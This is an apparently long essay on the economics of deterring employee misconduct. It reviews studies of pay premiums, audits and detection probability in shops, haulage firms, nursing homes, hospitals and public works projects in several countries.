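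The length of time studied also matters. European towns elected new mayors during the study period, and the higher salary may have influenced who stood. Ghana's pay rise went to officers already in post, and the drivers' records end about two years later, before many officers could have left. Over that period, the rise could work only by changing the behaviour of people used to taking bribes, and they had no new reason to expect punishment.

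## Whether higher pay reduces theft and unsafe work in firms

Firms that pay more than their competitors tend to lose less to theft and have fewer accidents. Fear of dismissal probably explains some of this. But better-paid staff also stay longer, gain experience and feel fairly treated, and in the studies of safety these effects seem to matter at least as much as fear of dismissal. Misconduct is easier to measure in firms than in governments, since shops count their stock and haulage companies know when their trucks crash.

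### The same wage in different labour markets

A firm that pays well may also train its staff better, supervise them more closely or choose them more carefully, and any of these could reduce misconduct. Cappelli and Chauvin (1991), in *An Interplant Test of the Efficiency Wage Hypothesis*, reduced this problem by comparing plants owned by one manufacturer. The plants paid the same wage, but workers' outside options varied because other local employers paid more in some places than in others.

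Suppose every plant pays 100. The job premium is 30 in a town where similar jobs pay 70, and 10 in a town where they pay 90. If workers have a 0.10 chance of being caught shirking and keep what they gain either way, the threat of dismissal deters shirking that gains them up to 3 in the first town but only up to 1 in the second.

Cappelli and Chauvin measured misconduct by the number of workers each plant dismissed for disciplinary reasons. Plants that paid larger wage premiums dismissed fewer. Dismissals were also lower where local labour market conditions gave workers more to lose by shirking.

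The number of dismissals depends on how strict managers are as well as how workers behave. A plant that pays far above local rates can easily replace anyone it dismisses, so its managers could be stricter. That would raise dismissals at such plants, whereas Cappelli and Chauvin found fewer. But some managers may have hesitated to dismiss people who would never find such good pay again, which would reduce dismissals without any change in conduct.

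Even if conduct did improve, the reason may be gratitude for good pay or a better choice of applicants rather than fear of dismissal. The result on labour market conditions is some evidence for fear of dismissal, because a shortage of other jobs makes dismissal worse for employees without making their wage more generous.

### Theft from convenience stores

In *Can Wages Buy Honesty?*, Chen and Sandino (2012) studied theft in US convenience stores. They compared each store's wages with pay for similar jobs in the same sector and region. According to *Paying for Employee Honesty*, a summary in the magazine strategy+business, the main sample covered more than 250 stores in 31 large chains, and most of the data came from 2004 and 2005. The researchers accounted for staff skills, supervisor turnover, and local unemployment and crime.

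They looked at cash shortages (money missing from the till) and inventory shrinkage (stock that disappears without a recorded sale). Both were lower where relative pay was higher, but both can include losses other than employee theft. Chen told the University of Illinois News Bureau that shrinkage could also come from shoplifting. If well-paid staff watch customers more carefully, shrinkage will fall even if the staff steal as much as before. Shoplifting doesn't affect cash shortages, but these include honest mistakes in giving change, which better cashiers make less often.

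Pay made more difference in stores where several people worked the same shift. Colleagues can witness a theft or take part in it. According to The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, having co-workers present discouraged theft of cash more than theft of stock, perhaps because employees consider taking money more serious than taking goods. Stock theft was a particular problem in stores with more than one person on duty, but much less so where relative pay was high. Chen and Sandino concluded that higher pay encourages honest norms among co-workers and so makes collusion less likely.

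The same pattern could arise without any change in norms. Suppose employees are paired at random on shared shifts, and theft on those shifts requires both to be willing. If a pay rise cuts the share of employees willing to steal from 50 to 40 per cent, theft by people working alone falls by a fifth, but the share of pairs in which both are willing falls from 25 to 16 per cent, a drop of more than a third.

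Chen argued that the effect of wages probably lasts, unlike the short-lived shock of a pay cut, because the study compared established differences in pay. Those differences may well have been long-standing, but the chains chose their own wages, and a chain that pays well may also be better run in ways the researchers could not measure.

### What a pay rise costs the employer

Chen and Sandino estimated the costs and savings of raising pay at a medium-sized chain. The Journalist's Resource reports that an extra $1 an hour would cost $16,285 a year and prevent $6,362 of theft, or 39 per cent of the cost. These figures appear to describe a single store, because $16,285 would cover the raise for 16,285 hours of work, which is just under two people on duty around the clock.

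An employer who raised pay only to stop theft would therefore lose $9,923 a year per store. Preventing a dollar of theft would cost $2.56 in wages, partly because employees who would never have stolen also get the raise. On these figures, the employer would do better to tolerate the theft than to raise pay, or to spend the money on stock checks if each dollar spent on them prevented more than 39 cents of theft.

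The pay rise could still be worthwhile if it brought other benefits worth at least $9,923, such as harder work or lower turnover. If replacing an employee cost $1,000, lower turnover alone would be enough only if the store had at least ten fewer departures a year. The store's hours amount to about eight full-time jobs, so this would be possible only if staff were leaving very often.

The criminologist Hollinger (2013) was more optimistic in *What Is the Relationship between Wages and Employee Theft?* Hollinger wrote that a pay rise would "essentially pay for itself", and suggested that a higher US minimum wage might increase retailers' profits by reducing theft. The first claim relies on benefits that Chen and Sandino only speculated about. In the second, Hollinger overlooks that they measured pay relative to other employers. A higher minimum wage also raises pay at competing shops, so a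 store could bear the full cost while its relative pay stayed the same.

The effect of higher pay also depends on the value of what employees can steal. For a full-time employee, an extra $1 an hour adds about $2,080 a year to the job premium. With a detection probability of 0.05 and one year's premium at stake, the Becker–Stigler condition implies that this raises the largest theft deterred by about $109, enough to cover a carton of cigarettes but not a $10,000 ring. Chen and Sandino expected similar results in restaurants and department stores, but strategy+business notes an exception for casinos and jewellery shops, where a single theft can be worth far more than any likely premium.

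### The same pay cut, explained well and badly

*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) provides unusually direct evidence that fairness affects theft. After losing two large contracts, a US manufacturer cut pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one, chosen at random, the company president spent about 90 minutes explaining the cut, apologising and answering questions. At the other, a vice president announced the cut in about 15 minutes and showed no regret. A third plant kept its normal pay.

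During the pay cut, 8.9 per cent of stock went missing at the plant given a poor explanation for it, 5.7 per cent at the plant given a good one and 3.7 per cent at the plant with normal pay. The three plants had similar rates of loss before the cut and after the company restored full pay.

Workers at the first two plants lost the same share of their pay, so neither a smaller job premium nor a greater need for money easily explains the difference in theft between the plants. The premium also hardly changed, because a 15 per cent cut for ten weeks costs a worker a week and a half's pay, which is little compared with the value of a job that might last for years. A worker who thought only about that value would have had almost no new reason to steal.

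Deterrence could still explain the difference in theft if workers who got the poor explanation did not believe that the cut was temporary, since they may then have thought their jobs had lost much of their value. Twelve of the 52 workers at that plant resigned during the cut, compared with at most one at either of the others, and someone about to leave has little to fear from dismissal. Greenberg could not trace thefts to individuals, so it is unclear whether those who left were the ones who stole. Because each explanation was given at only one plant, some unknown difference between the plants could also have contributed.

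*Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey of staff at 18 fast-food restaurants, found that employees' views on whether procedures were fair helped to explain how much theft they observed, but their views on whether pay was fair did not. Staff who are paid more but treated arbitrarily may therefore be less honest than their wage alone would predict.

### Truck drivers' pay and crashes

Unsafe driving, such as speeding or skipping a rest break to save time, resembles other unsafe shortcuts more than theft does. Crashes are an imperfect measure of such shortcuts, since many result from honest mistakes or other people's driving.

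*Paying for Safety* (Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo, 2002) used three sets of US data, all from before electronic monitoring of drivers' hours became common. Higher pay was associated with fewer crashes in all three, but the size of the effect varied widely.

| Data | What the researchers compared | Change in crashes with 10 per cent more pay |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 haulage firms | Pay per mile | About 5 per cent fewer |
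| The same firms | Pay per mile, bonuses, insurance and other compensation | 9.2 per cent fewer |
| 11,540 drivers at J.B. Hunt | Drivers on different base rates | 34 per cent lower risk |
| The same drivers | Raises received during the study | 6 per cent lower risk |
| Drivers surveyed at truck stops | Pay per mile | 21 per cent lower risk |

The two figures for J.B. Hunt, a large haulage firm, show why the estimates vary. A driver's base rate was usually the rate at hiring, when the firm would have offered more to people with better records and more experience. The 34 per cent figure therefore includes the effects of differences between drivers that the researchers could not measure. The 6 per cent figure concerns raises, so it comes closer to the effect of pay on conduct, but Belzer and colleagues warn that drivers who received a raise tended to be safer anyway. The truck-stop survey relied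 on drivers' own reports of crashes, and its statistical model was not significant overall.

J.B. Hunt raised pay to reduce crashes and turnover. Average base pay rose from 26.2 to 33.6 cents a mile, and the average raise was 38 per cent among drivers who received one. At about 9,190 miles a month, the difference in base pay is roughly $8,000 a year. If competitors did not match it, drivers had much more to lose by being dismissed for unsafe driving.

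The workforce also changed. Drivers' average age rose from 38.0 to 41.6 between two 13-month periods, far more than the same people would have aged. The firm had also promised to get drivers home within two weeks of a request, which may have made them less tired or unhappy.

Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, tried to separate the effect of higher pay on drivers' behaviour from its effects on who joins and who stays. They studied a large haulage firm that raised pay by an average of 39.1 per cent in February 1997. Crashes fell among drivers who worked there both before and after the rise, even after the researchers allowed for age and driving experience, so new recruits cannot explain the fall. Drivers were also less likely to leave when pay was higher, but this reduced crashes only by keeping older and more experienced people.

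Deterrence could explain the remaining effect, but so could gratitude or less worry about money. Drivers who stay through a pay rise may also differ from those who leave. The researchers refer to motivation and incentives in general, and their result does not show that fear of dismissal is the cause.

Another possible explanation is that better-paid drivers work shorter hours and so are less tired. Belzer and colleagues found that average hours peaked at about 65 a week when pay was 31.4 cents a mile, then fell to about 51 at 42.1 cents. At J.B. Hunt, however, pay rose from just below 31.4 cents to just above it, and average monthly mileage hardly changed. Shorter hours therefore probably did not cause much of the improvement there.

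Paying by the mile complicates deterrence because a higher rate also makes hurrying more profitable. An extra 50 miles brought in $13.10 at the old average rate and $16.80 at the new one. The raise therefore increased both what drivers could lose if caught taking a shortcut and what they could gain from taking it. A higher salary would not have increased the gain.

Belzer and colleagues argue that it may not matter for public policy whether higher pay attracts safer drivers or makes existing drivers safer, because roads become safer either way. A single firm's drivers do become safer either way, but the industry's may not. If one firm hires safe drivers away from its competitors, the competitors have to hire from those who remain. Roads become safer only if higher pay brings better drivers into the industry, keeps experienced ones from leaving it or changes how people drive.

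Later studies support a link between pay and safety but do not establish its cause. *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* (2024) found fewer crashes at firms in areas where drivers earned more relative to the median household income. Household income only roughly measures a driver's outside option, since a household may have two earners or none. Land Line, a magazine published by a truck drivers' association, reports that another study by Belzer found 1 per cent fewer crashes for each 1 per cent of extra pay. This estimate is close to the earlier one for total compensation across firms.

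### Minimum wages and care in nursing homes

Ruffini (2024), *Worker Earnings, Service Quality, and Firm Profitability*, used increases in the minimum wage to study US nursing homes, where low-paid assistants provide much of the daily care. The law raised wages in these homes, whereas J.B. Hunt chose when to raise pay and what else to change. After the increases, inspectors found fewer violations, residents had fewer preventable health problems, and fewer residents died.

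Fear of losing a higher wage is an unlikely explanation, because a minimum wage also applies to the other jobs an assistant might take. If an assistant and a local shop worker both earn the minimum before and after an increase, the assistant's job never pays more than the shop job.

The pay rises were also small. In an earlier version of the study, Ruffini found that a 10 per cent increase in the minimum wage raised the earnings of low-skilled nursing home workers by only 1 to 2 per cent, or $250 to $500 for someone on $25,000 a year. Even if pay elsewhere stayed the same, a 10 per cent chance of being caught and losing a year of that extra pay would raise the gain needed to make a shortcut worthwhile by only $25 to $50.

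Lower turnover is a more likely explanation. Ruffini found that fewer workers left and more new recruits stayed. Assistants who have cared for the same residents for months are more likely to notice when something is wrong. Better applicants and greater effort may have helped too.

Deterrence is still possible, because the fall in turnover suggests that the job became more attractive compared with the alternatives. If an assistant earns $10 an hour and a warehouse pays $12, raising the minimum to $11 halves the gap. Employers might also hire less after the increase, which would make a new job harder to find. In either case, workers would lose somewhat more by being dismissed, even though the law had raised wages everywhere.

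Inspection violations include failures by managers, such as leaving too few people on a shift, as well as shortcuts by assistants. PHI, a US organisation that studies the care workforce, notes in its summary of the research that the reduction came mostly from less serious violations. The evidence that higher pay prevents serious violations is therefore weaker than the fall in the total might suggest.

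### How far the results apply to professionals

Part of the benefit of higher pay in trucking and nursing homes came from keeping people long enough to become good at their jobs. A law firm or hospital whose senior staff already stay for many years has less to gain this way. Doubling their salaries would increase their job premiums, but it probably wouldn't bring the same improvement that a haulage firm gets from a more experienced workforce.

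Deterrence may be stronger or weaker among professionals, depending on what they could gain. Chen expected the store results to apply elsewhere only where the gain from stealing was not very large compared with the possible pay premium. An accountant may have a much larger premium than a shop assistant but also the chance to hide a fraud worth millions. An engineer who skips a test may gain only a free afternoon, so a large premium could deter them even if detection were unlikely. The gain is harder to judge when the shortcut brings a bonus or promotion, for instance where pay depends on sales targets or share options.

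Professionals may also break rules for their employer's benefit. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which Armstrong, Kepler, Larcker and Shi argue that false financial reports depend on the incentives of rank-and-file employees as well as executives. Findings about theft from a till can't be applied to this kind of misconduct, because a shop wants to catch the thief, while a firm may be content with an accountant who makes its results look better.

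The studies of low-paid work also concern misconduct that leaves traces. Missing stock is noticed within the week, crashes are hard to hide, and inspectors visit nursing homes. But if an engineer skips a test, the effects may not be visible for years, if ever. A large salary gives the engineer a reason to avoid being caught, which is also a reason to conceal the skipped test.

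## How the chance of being caught changes the effect of pay

In the Becker–Stigler condition, the job premium is multiplied by the probability of detection, so no premium deters misconduct if that probability is zero. To deter misconduct that gains the employee 10, an employer needs a premium of 990 at a detection probability of 0.01, but only 10 at 0.50 and 1.1 at 0.90.

If the employee keeps the gain even when caught, as with a skipped test, the pay premium needed at a 0.90 chance of being caught is about 11 rather than 1.1. Close supervision can replace most of the premium when the risk is bribery or theft, but much less of it when the risk is unsafe shortcuts.

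Pay doesn't necessarily affect conduct most where detection is most likely. Suppose two purchasing managers can each take a kickback of 10, and one has a job premium of 10 and the other 30.

| Detection probability | Largest gain deterred, premium of 10 | Largest gain deterred, premium of 30 | Who takes the kickback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.1 | 3.3 | Both |
| 0.30 | 4.3 | 12.9 | Only the manager with the smaller premium |
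| 0.60 | 15 | 45 | Neither |

Pay makes the two managers behave differently only in the middle row. Extra pay is wasted where offenders are unlikely to be caught, and also where they are so likely to be caught that even badly paid staff behave.

### Hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires

Each of the 33 public hospitals in Buenos Aires bought its own supplies through a purchasing manager. *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina* (Schargrodsky, Mera and Weinschelbaum, 2000) examines 15 basic products, such as syringes, saline and oxygen. For the average product, the highest price was nearly five times the lowest. In September 1996 the city's health department began requiring hospitals to report what they paid. From October it regularly sent every hospital a comparison showing which hospitals had paid the most and the least for each product.

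Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, found that prices fell by 15 per cent during the first nine months of the crackdown. Prices then rose, but stayed 10 per cent below their level before it.

Prices could have fallen without any drop in kickbacks if managers bargained harder or learned about cheaper suppliers from the comparisons. The timing counts against learning from the comparisons, because Schargrodsky and colleagues found that prices had already fallen by 12 per cent in September, before the first comparison went out. However, their data included only one month from before the policy, so an unusually expensive August would exaggerate the fall.

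The purchasing managers earned $1,295 a month on average. Schargrodsky and colleagues estimated that this was $371 more than people with similar education and experience earned elsewhere. The premium ranged from less than zero to more than $1,100. Comparing hospitals over the whole period, Schargrodsky and colleagues found no clear relationship between a manager's premium and the prices the hospital paid.

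Di Tella and Schargrodsky then looked at the two phases of the crackdown separately. They expected managers to have feared detection most in the first phase and moderately in the second. The table uses their estimates, which Olken reproduces in his lecture slides. All changes are relative to prices before September 1996.

| Phase | Average change in prices | Further change if the manager's pay was 10 per cent higher relative to the outside option |
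|---|---|---|
| September 1996 to May 1997 | Down 14.6 per cent | Down about 1 per cent, but not statistically clear |
| June to December 1997 | Down 9.7 per cent | Down about 2.4 per cent |

The estimates also imply that a hospital whose manager had no premium paid about 10 per cent less than before in the first phase, but roughly the old prices in the second. This fits the theory. Even managers with little to lose were careful while they expected close scrutiny, but once it eased, only the better-paid ones still had a reason to be.

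The evidence that pay had an effect in the second phase is stronger than the evidence that the effect differed between the two phases. The margin of error for the first phase includes an effect as large as the one in the second, so pay may have mattered just as much when audits were most intense. Nobody asked the managers how likely they thought punishment was, either. In the slides, Olken calls the result perhaps convincing but probably not the last word.

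It is also unclear what the managers had to fear. The city never investigated or removed a purchasing manager on the basis of the price data. Schargrodsky and colleagues suggest that prices gradually rose again as managers realised this. But if managers had come to think that punishment was impossible, their pay should also have stopped mattering, so the later result makes sense only if they still saw some risk. Whether they did is as hard to confirm here as the loss of fear in Hong Kong after 1997.

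Evidence from Venezuelan hospitals is less favourable to high pay. *Pay for honesty?* (2008), a briefing from the anti-corruption resource centre U4, reports that hospitals that paid their purchasing managers more also paid more for supplies. Staff estimated that graft had a 31 per cent chance of being detected, which would be high enough for a good salary to deter much of it. But many hospitals said they had never punished anyone for misconduct, and 40 per cent had never investigated possible graft. If only one detected case in ten led to dismissal, the chance of being caught and dismissed would be about 3 per cent.

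Impunity explains why higher pay did not lower the prices hospitals paid, but not why prices were higher where pay was higher. The researchers suspected that some hospital directors and purchasing managers were colluding, so that the same people received both a generous salary and a share of the graft. Doctors in Venezuela were absent less often where detection was more likely, as the theory predicts, but they were also absent less often where their pay was lower, which does not fit the theory well.

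### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, assigned scrutiny at random, unlike in Buenos Aires. The study covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with sand, rocks and gravel. Before building began, officials in some villages learned that government auditors would certainly inspect their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4 per cent.

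To find out how much money went missing, engineers dug samples from each finished road and estimated what the materials had cost. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the estimated total cost with what the village claimed to have spent. His team also built four short test roads to measure ordinary losses, because some sand blows away and some gravel sinks.

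In villages without the promised audit, 27.7 per cent of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages with it. Olken calculated the reduction in several ways and put it at about eight percentage points. Villages that had one audit during construction did no better than those audited only afterwards, so the threat of an audit probably mattered more than any corrections the auditors ordered.

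Nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, which is perhaps more surprising than the reduction, since the simplest version of the theory predicts almost no theft. The auditors seem to have been reasonably honest, because their administrative scores were worse in villages where the engineers found more money missing. But most of what they found was missing receipts or irregular tendering, which rarely proves theft. The chance of punishment therefore stayed well below 100 per cent, even though every project was inspected. Outside reviewers at an AI developer would have the same difficulty proving misconduct if they found mainly faulty paperwork.

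Officials also had little pay to lose. Members of the teams that ran the projects received about $50 each for the whole job, while about $2,100 went missing from an average project. The main penalties were embarrassment at a public meeting, possible loss of future projects and, for village heads, defeat at the next election. Audits had their largest effect where the head faced re-election within two years, with the estimated share of missing money falling to 6 per cent.

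The same audit deterred more theft where an official had more to lose, which supports the idea that detection and the value of the post multiply each other. But Olken did not assign the elections at random, so village heads close to an election may have differed in other ways. The result also concerns an elected post rather than a salary.

Olken also tested whether monitoring by villagers could replace audits. His team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, and in some villages added anonymous comment forms. More people came and more of them discussed corruption, but the total amount missing hardly changed. The invitations reduced the theft of wages, which workers had a personal reason to check, but had no effect on missing materials. The comment forms reduced losses only where schools distributed them, which stopped village leaders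 from giving the forms mainly to their supporters.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Since 2003 Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spend federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors visit for a week or two and send their reports to prosecutors, the police and the local legislature. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compared municipalities that had been audited before with others that were having their first audit. The lottery determined which group each municipality was in, and both groups were equally likely to be audited again.

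Corruption was 8 per cent lower in municipalities that had been audited before. In municipalities with local media to report the news, each audited neighbour also reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent. The official odds of an audit had not changed, so Avis and colleagues concluded that mayors had revised their view of the risk. Mayors had reason to do this, because an earlier audit made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20 per cent more likely. The audits did not reduce mismanagement, which is consistent with their deterring misconduct rather than preventing mistakes.

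Avis and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which the audit agency told 120 municipalities in 2009 that it would pick 30 of them for an audit a year later. This raised their chance of being audited by about 20 percentage points. Zamboni and Litschig (2015) found that the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about a fifth.

Avis and colleagues also used a mathematical model of mayors' choices to compare three policies.

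| Simulated change | Effect on corruption |
|---|---|
| Legal and other non-electoral costs of corruption rise by 5 per cent | Down about 20 per cent |
| Chance that voters learn of corruption rises by 5 percentage points | Down 9 per cent among first-term mayors, 1 per cent among second-term mayors |
| Value of holding office rises by the average amount stolen | Down 3 per cent among first-term mayors |

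Raising the value of office, for example through a higher salary, reduced corruption the least. Even if the average mayor's post gained as much in value as the mayor typically stole, almost all of the corruption would remain. These results come from simulations and depend on how the model represents mayors and voters. The small effect of raising the value of office also reflects conditions in Brazil, where punishment by voters is uncertain.

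A short crackdown could in theory have a lasting effect because corrupt officials protect one another. In a model in Olken's slides, the probability of detection equals the share of officials who are honest. With a premium of 30 and a bribe of 10, an official stays honest only if fewer than 75 per cent of colleagues are corrupt, so an office where 80 per cent are corrupt stays corrupt. If the government raised the premium to 45, officials would start to refuse bribes, detection would become more likely and the rest would follow. The government could then cut the premium back to 30 and officials would remain honest. Prices in Buenos Aires began to rise again within a year, which suggests that the crackdown there was not enough to produce a lasting change. But each hospital had only one purchasing manager, so the model may not apply there.

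### Misconduct that nobody checks

The Becker–Stigler condition applies separately to each kind of misconduct. With a premium of 30, an employee who has a 0.50 chance of being caught stealing materials would refuse gains up to 30. If the chance of being caught giving jobs to relatives is only 0.02, the same employee would accept any gain above 0.6 for doing so. Better auditing of materials would not reduce the hiring of relatives, and might increase it if employees look for a substitute for theft.

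Something similar happened in Indonesia, where auditors of village road projects inspected the accounts and the road but not the list of workers. In a household survey, Olken found that audits raised the chance of paid work on the project by about 8 percentage points more for relatives of village officials than for other villagers, and by about 14 points more for relatives of the project's head.

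An honest official who feared the audit might also have hired relatives because he trusted them to work hard. Olken doubted this, since audits did not similarly increase the hiring of people with many social ties, who might be equally trustworthy. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Even if all the extra hiring was favouritism, it did not cancel out the benefit of the audits, because the villages spent more on actual materials and labour.

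How officials stole also depended on what was easy to check. In Olken's control villages, they reported prices almost exactly but inflated the quantities. The price of gravel is easy to look up, but measuring how much gravel is under a road requires digging.

Schargrodsky and colleagues describe a similar pattern among hospital doctors in Buenos Aires. Doctors said that a typical colleague missed about 4 per cent of working days but 14 per cent of contracted hours on the days he or she attended. Nurses gave higher figures for both. A full day's absence is easier to notice than an early departure, and the hospitals' attendance bonus depended on days rather than hours. The survey took place only once, so it cannot show whether the bonus led doctors to work short days instead of missing whole ones.

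### Why firms don't rely on severe penalties

Deterrence depends on the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty, so an employer could in theory spend almost nothing on detection and make the penalty very large. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that this was the cheapest way to deter crime, because a penalty that deters everyone never has to be imposed. Dickens and colleagues applied the idea to firms. If ordinary management catches one shirker in a hundred, a deposit of 100 times the gain from shirking is enough to deter it. For a gain of $1,000, the employee would hand over $100,000 and get it back at the end of the job if not caught shirking.

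Firms in the 1980s monitored their employees extensively. About 7 per cent of US private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors. Bank of America spent about $1 million a year, or nearly $300 per employee, monitoring the 3,500 staff of its credit card division. Many firms checked every expense claim, although the theory implies that they should check a few and punish cheats severely.

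Employers might tolerate some theft as a form of pay, as when staff finish the wine after a company party, but that does not explain misconduct that costs the employer far more than the employee gains. For example, after workers at the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant repeatedly slept in the control room, the plant was shut for more than 20 months and its owners paid about $14 million a month for replacement power.

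Dickens and colleagues considered several reasons why firms might avoid large penalties.

**Mistaken accusations.** Workers would demand high wages if an employer's mistake could cost them a large deposit, and careful monitoring makes such mistakes less likely. Dickens and colleagues doubted that this explained much of the monitoring employers do, because an employer needs only one reliable test, even if it rarely uses it. They added that workers objected strongly to computer monitoring, even though it was more accurate. But people may dislike constant surveillance and still want protection from false charges, which weakens this evidence.

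Firms could usually have taken a smaller deposit from workers who could not afford the full one, or paid nothing for the first few weeks. They rarely did either, so workers' lack of money cannot be the full explanation.

Even if forfeited deposits went to charity, a dishonest manager could still threaten to accuse a worker falsely and take the deposit unless the worker accepted worse conditions. But large firms paid higher wages than small firms, which suggests that employer dishonesty is not the main obstacle to deposits. If it were, large firms should be able to take bigger deposits and pay lower wages, because they have reputations to protect. Large firms may pay more for other reasons, though, such as the difficulty of supervising a big workforce.

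English and American courts refuse to enforce a contract term that penalises someone far beyond the loss they caused. A penalty large enough to deter misconduct that is rarely detected would usually be unenforceable for this reason. Dismissal does not count as such a penalty, even when the worker loses valuable seniority. This would explain why firms threaten dismissal rather than fines. However, few employment cases concerned penalty clauses, which suggests that employers seldom tried to use them.

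Managers may refuse to impose a punishment that seems out of proportion, and honest staff may resent an employer who demands a deposit. Dickens and colleagues suspected that these effects on morale were the most important reason firms avoid such measures. They cited a survey in which most households thought it unfair to auction a job to qualified applicants, but they had no measure of how much deposits would reduce a firm's output.

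The limits set by law and morale are together the most plausible solution to the puzzle. They also explain why a firm might use both high pay and monitoring. Once the penalty is limited to the loss of a job, the employer has to decide how much to spend on each. Suppose that each percentage point in the chance of detection costs $1,000 per employee a year, and that the firm wants to deter misconduct that would gain an employee $10,000. The figures below are in thousands of dollars.

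| Detection probability | Cost of monitoring | Job premium needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 190 | 195 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 23 | 53 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 7 | 67 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 1 | 91 |

The firm spends least with a detection probability of about 0.3 and a pay premium of about 23. A firm that relied mainly on pay or mainly on monitoring would spend far more. If monitoring became cheaper, for instance because software replaced inspectors, the firm would watch its staff more closely and pay them less.

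### Whether monitoring breeds resentment

This calculation leaves out any harm that monitoring does to morale. Employees who feel distrusted may work less hard, or may cheat whenever the inspector leaves. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, an experiment with call-centre staff, assumes that monitoring and strict punishment can reduce productivity and damage morale, but it varied how staff were paid and so did not test that claim. Dickens and colleagues' concern about morale is mainly with deposits and harsh penalties. If employees resent those, employers have a reason to monitor more.

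Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) test this more directly in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, they studied 768 employees of a US telemarketing company who phoned people to ask for donations. The researchers varied how closely the company monitored the calls while employees kept working under their usual supervisors.

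A significant fraction of employees cheated more when monitoring fell, as the theory predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond. If monitoring had been causing much of the misconduct, lighter monitoring should have improved conduct, but Nagin and colleagues don't report this. Their experiment only changed the amount of monitoring in a company that already monitored its staff, so it may have missed the resentment a firm would cause by introducing monitoring for the first time.

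The employees who took advantage of lighter monitoring tended to be those who thought the employer unfair or uncaring. Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such trials, reports that the change in the ratio of bad calls to good ones differed by 78 per cent between the opportunistic employees and the rest. Poor treatment may have made people willing to cheat, or people inclined to cheat may have judged the employer harshly to excuse themselves. The researchers assigned the level of monitoring but not the quality of treatment, so they could not tell which explanation was right. Greenberg's comparison of the two pay cuts gives some support to the first, because theft there varied with the employer's behaviour.

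The employees who behaved the same however closely the company watched them were not weighing the risk, so neither a higher chance of being caught nor a larger job premium would have deterred them much. An employer who cannot identify these employees has to pay for monitoring and premiums across the whole workforce, and must avoid making honest employees feel like suspects.

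## Future income, pensions and clawbacks as things to lose

An employee who is dismissed loses a salary and may also lose future promotions, a pension and unvested shares. The Becker–Stigler condition assumes that people consider these losses when deciding how to act now. Studies of local officials in India and Brazil test that assumption without relying on differences in official pay.

### A wage rise for labourers in Orissa

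India's rural employment scheme entitled every rural household to up to 100 days of paid work a year, mostly on roads and irrigation. Local officials recorded who had worked, claimed the money from the government and usually paid the labourers in cash. They could steal by underpaying people or by reporting days that nobody had worked. If a labourer worked 10 days for 45 rupees a day and the official reported 20 days at the legal wage of 55, the government would pay 1,100 rupees, the labourer would get 450 and the official would keep 650.

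On 1 May 2007 the state of Orissa (now Odisha) raised the legal wage from 55 to 70 rupees. Labourers' actual earnings did not rise, so the same false report now brought the official 950 rupees. In *Corruption Dynamics*, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012) used this change to test whether officials protect a job because of what they expect to steal in it later, which they call the golden goose effect.

When officials can pocket wages for invented days of work, a permanent rise in the daily wage has two opposite effects on theft. Each invented day brings in more money, which encourages officials to steal now. But their job also becomes more lucrative in future, which gives them a reason to steal less so that they don't lose it. A temporary rise would have only the first effect.

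About 30 per cent of the projects paid workers by the amount of work done, such as the volume of earth moved, and these piece rates did not change in May. An official running a piece-rate project could steal no more from it than before, but might have daily-wage projects planned for the following weeks. Theft from piece-rate projects should therefore have fallen if officials cared about keeping the job, and stayed the same if they cared only about today's gain.

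Niehaus and Sukhtankar measured theft by comparing the official records with interviews of the households named in them. They sampled 1,938 households but could not approach 439, mainly because of tension around a mining company and a request from Maoist rebels to stay out of some areas. They interviewed 1,328 households, of which only 821 confirmed that a member had worked on a project during the period. Roughly three-quarters of the recorded spending never reached labourers.

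After the wage rise, theft from piece-rate projects fell by about 78 rupees a day per village, from an average of 102. The estimated fall was larger when the researchers used neighbouring Andhra Pradesh as a comparison, although that state had revised its own piece rates a few weeks earlier. False reporting on daily-wage projects did not clearly change overall. It rose where officials had no more daily-wage projects coming up, and rose less, if at all, where every upcoming project paid a daily wage.

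Niehaus and Sukhtankar estimate that a permanent wage increase raised theft by 64 per cent less than a temporary one would have. If a temporary increase had raised theft by 100 rupees, the permanent one would have raised it by 36. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 8 to 120 per cent, so in this example the permanent increase could have raised theft by as much as 92 rupees or reduced it by as much as 20.

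Rasmusen's satiation theory could also explain why officials who expected to be richer stole less. But if it did, money already stolen should have had the same effect as money still to come. Theft fell consistently when officials had more opportunities to steal in the future, but not when they had had more in the past, which suggests that fear of losing the job is the better explanation. The researchers also found no sign that senior officials visited villages more often after the wage rise.

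The threat was modest because India's constitution makes it hard to dismiss a civil servant without an inquiry, so the usual punishment was suspension or transfer to a worse post. Many officials also moved on within a year or two. Future income still seems to have influenced them, which suggests that it could matter more in jobs that people expect to keep for decades.

### When auditors close one source of illicit income

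The value of the post includes only lawful pay, but a corrupt official who loses the post also loses future illicit income, which may be far larger. In Orissa, Niehaus and Sukhtankar estimate that theft per village was about 150 times the pay of the village head, and theft per block (a group of villages) was about 1,100 times the pay of the official in charge of it. Several people may have shared the money, so one official's illicit income was probably smaller. But if it was 50 times the salary, doubling the salary would raise the total the official could lose by only about 2 per cent.

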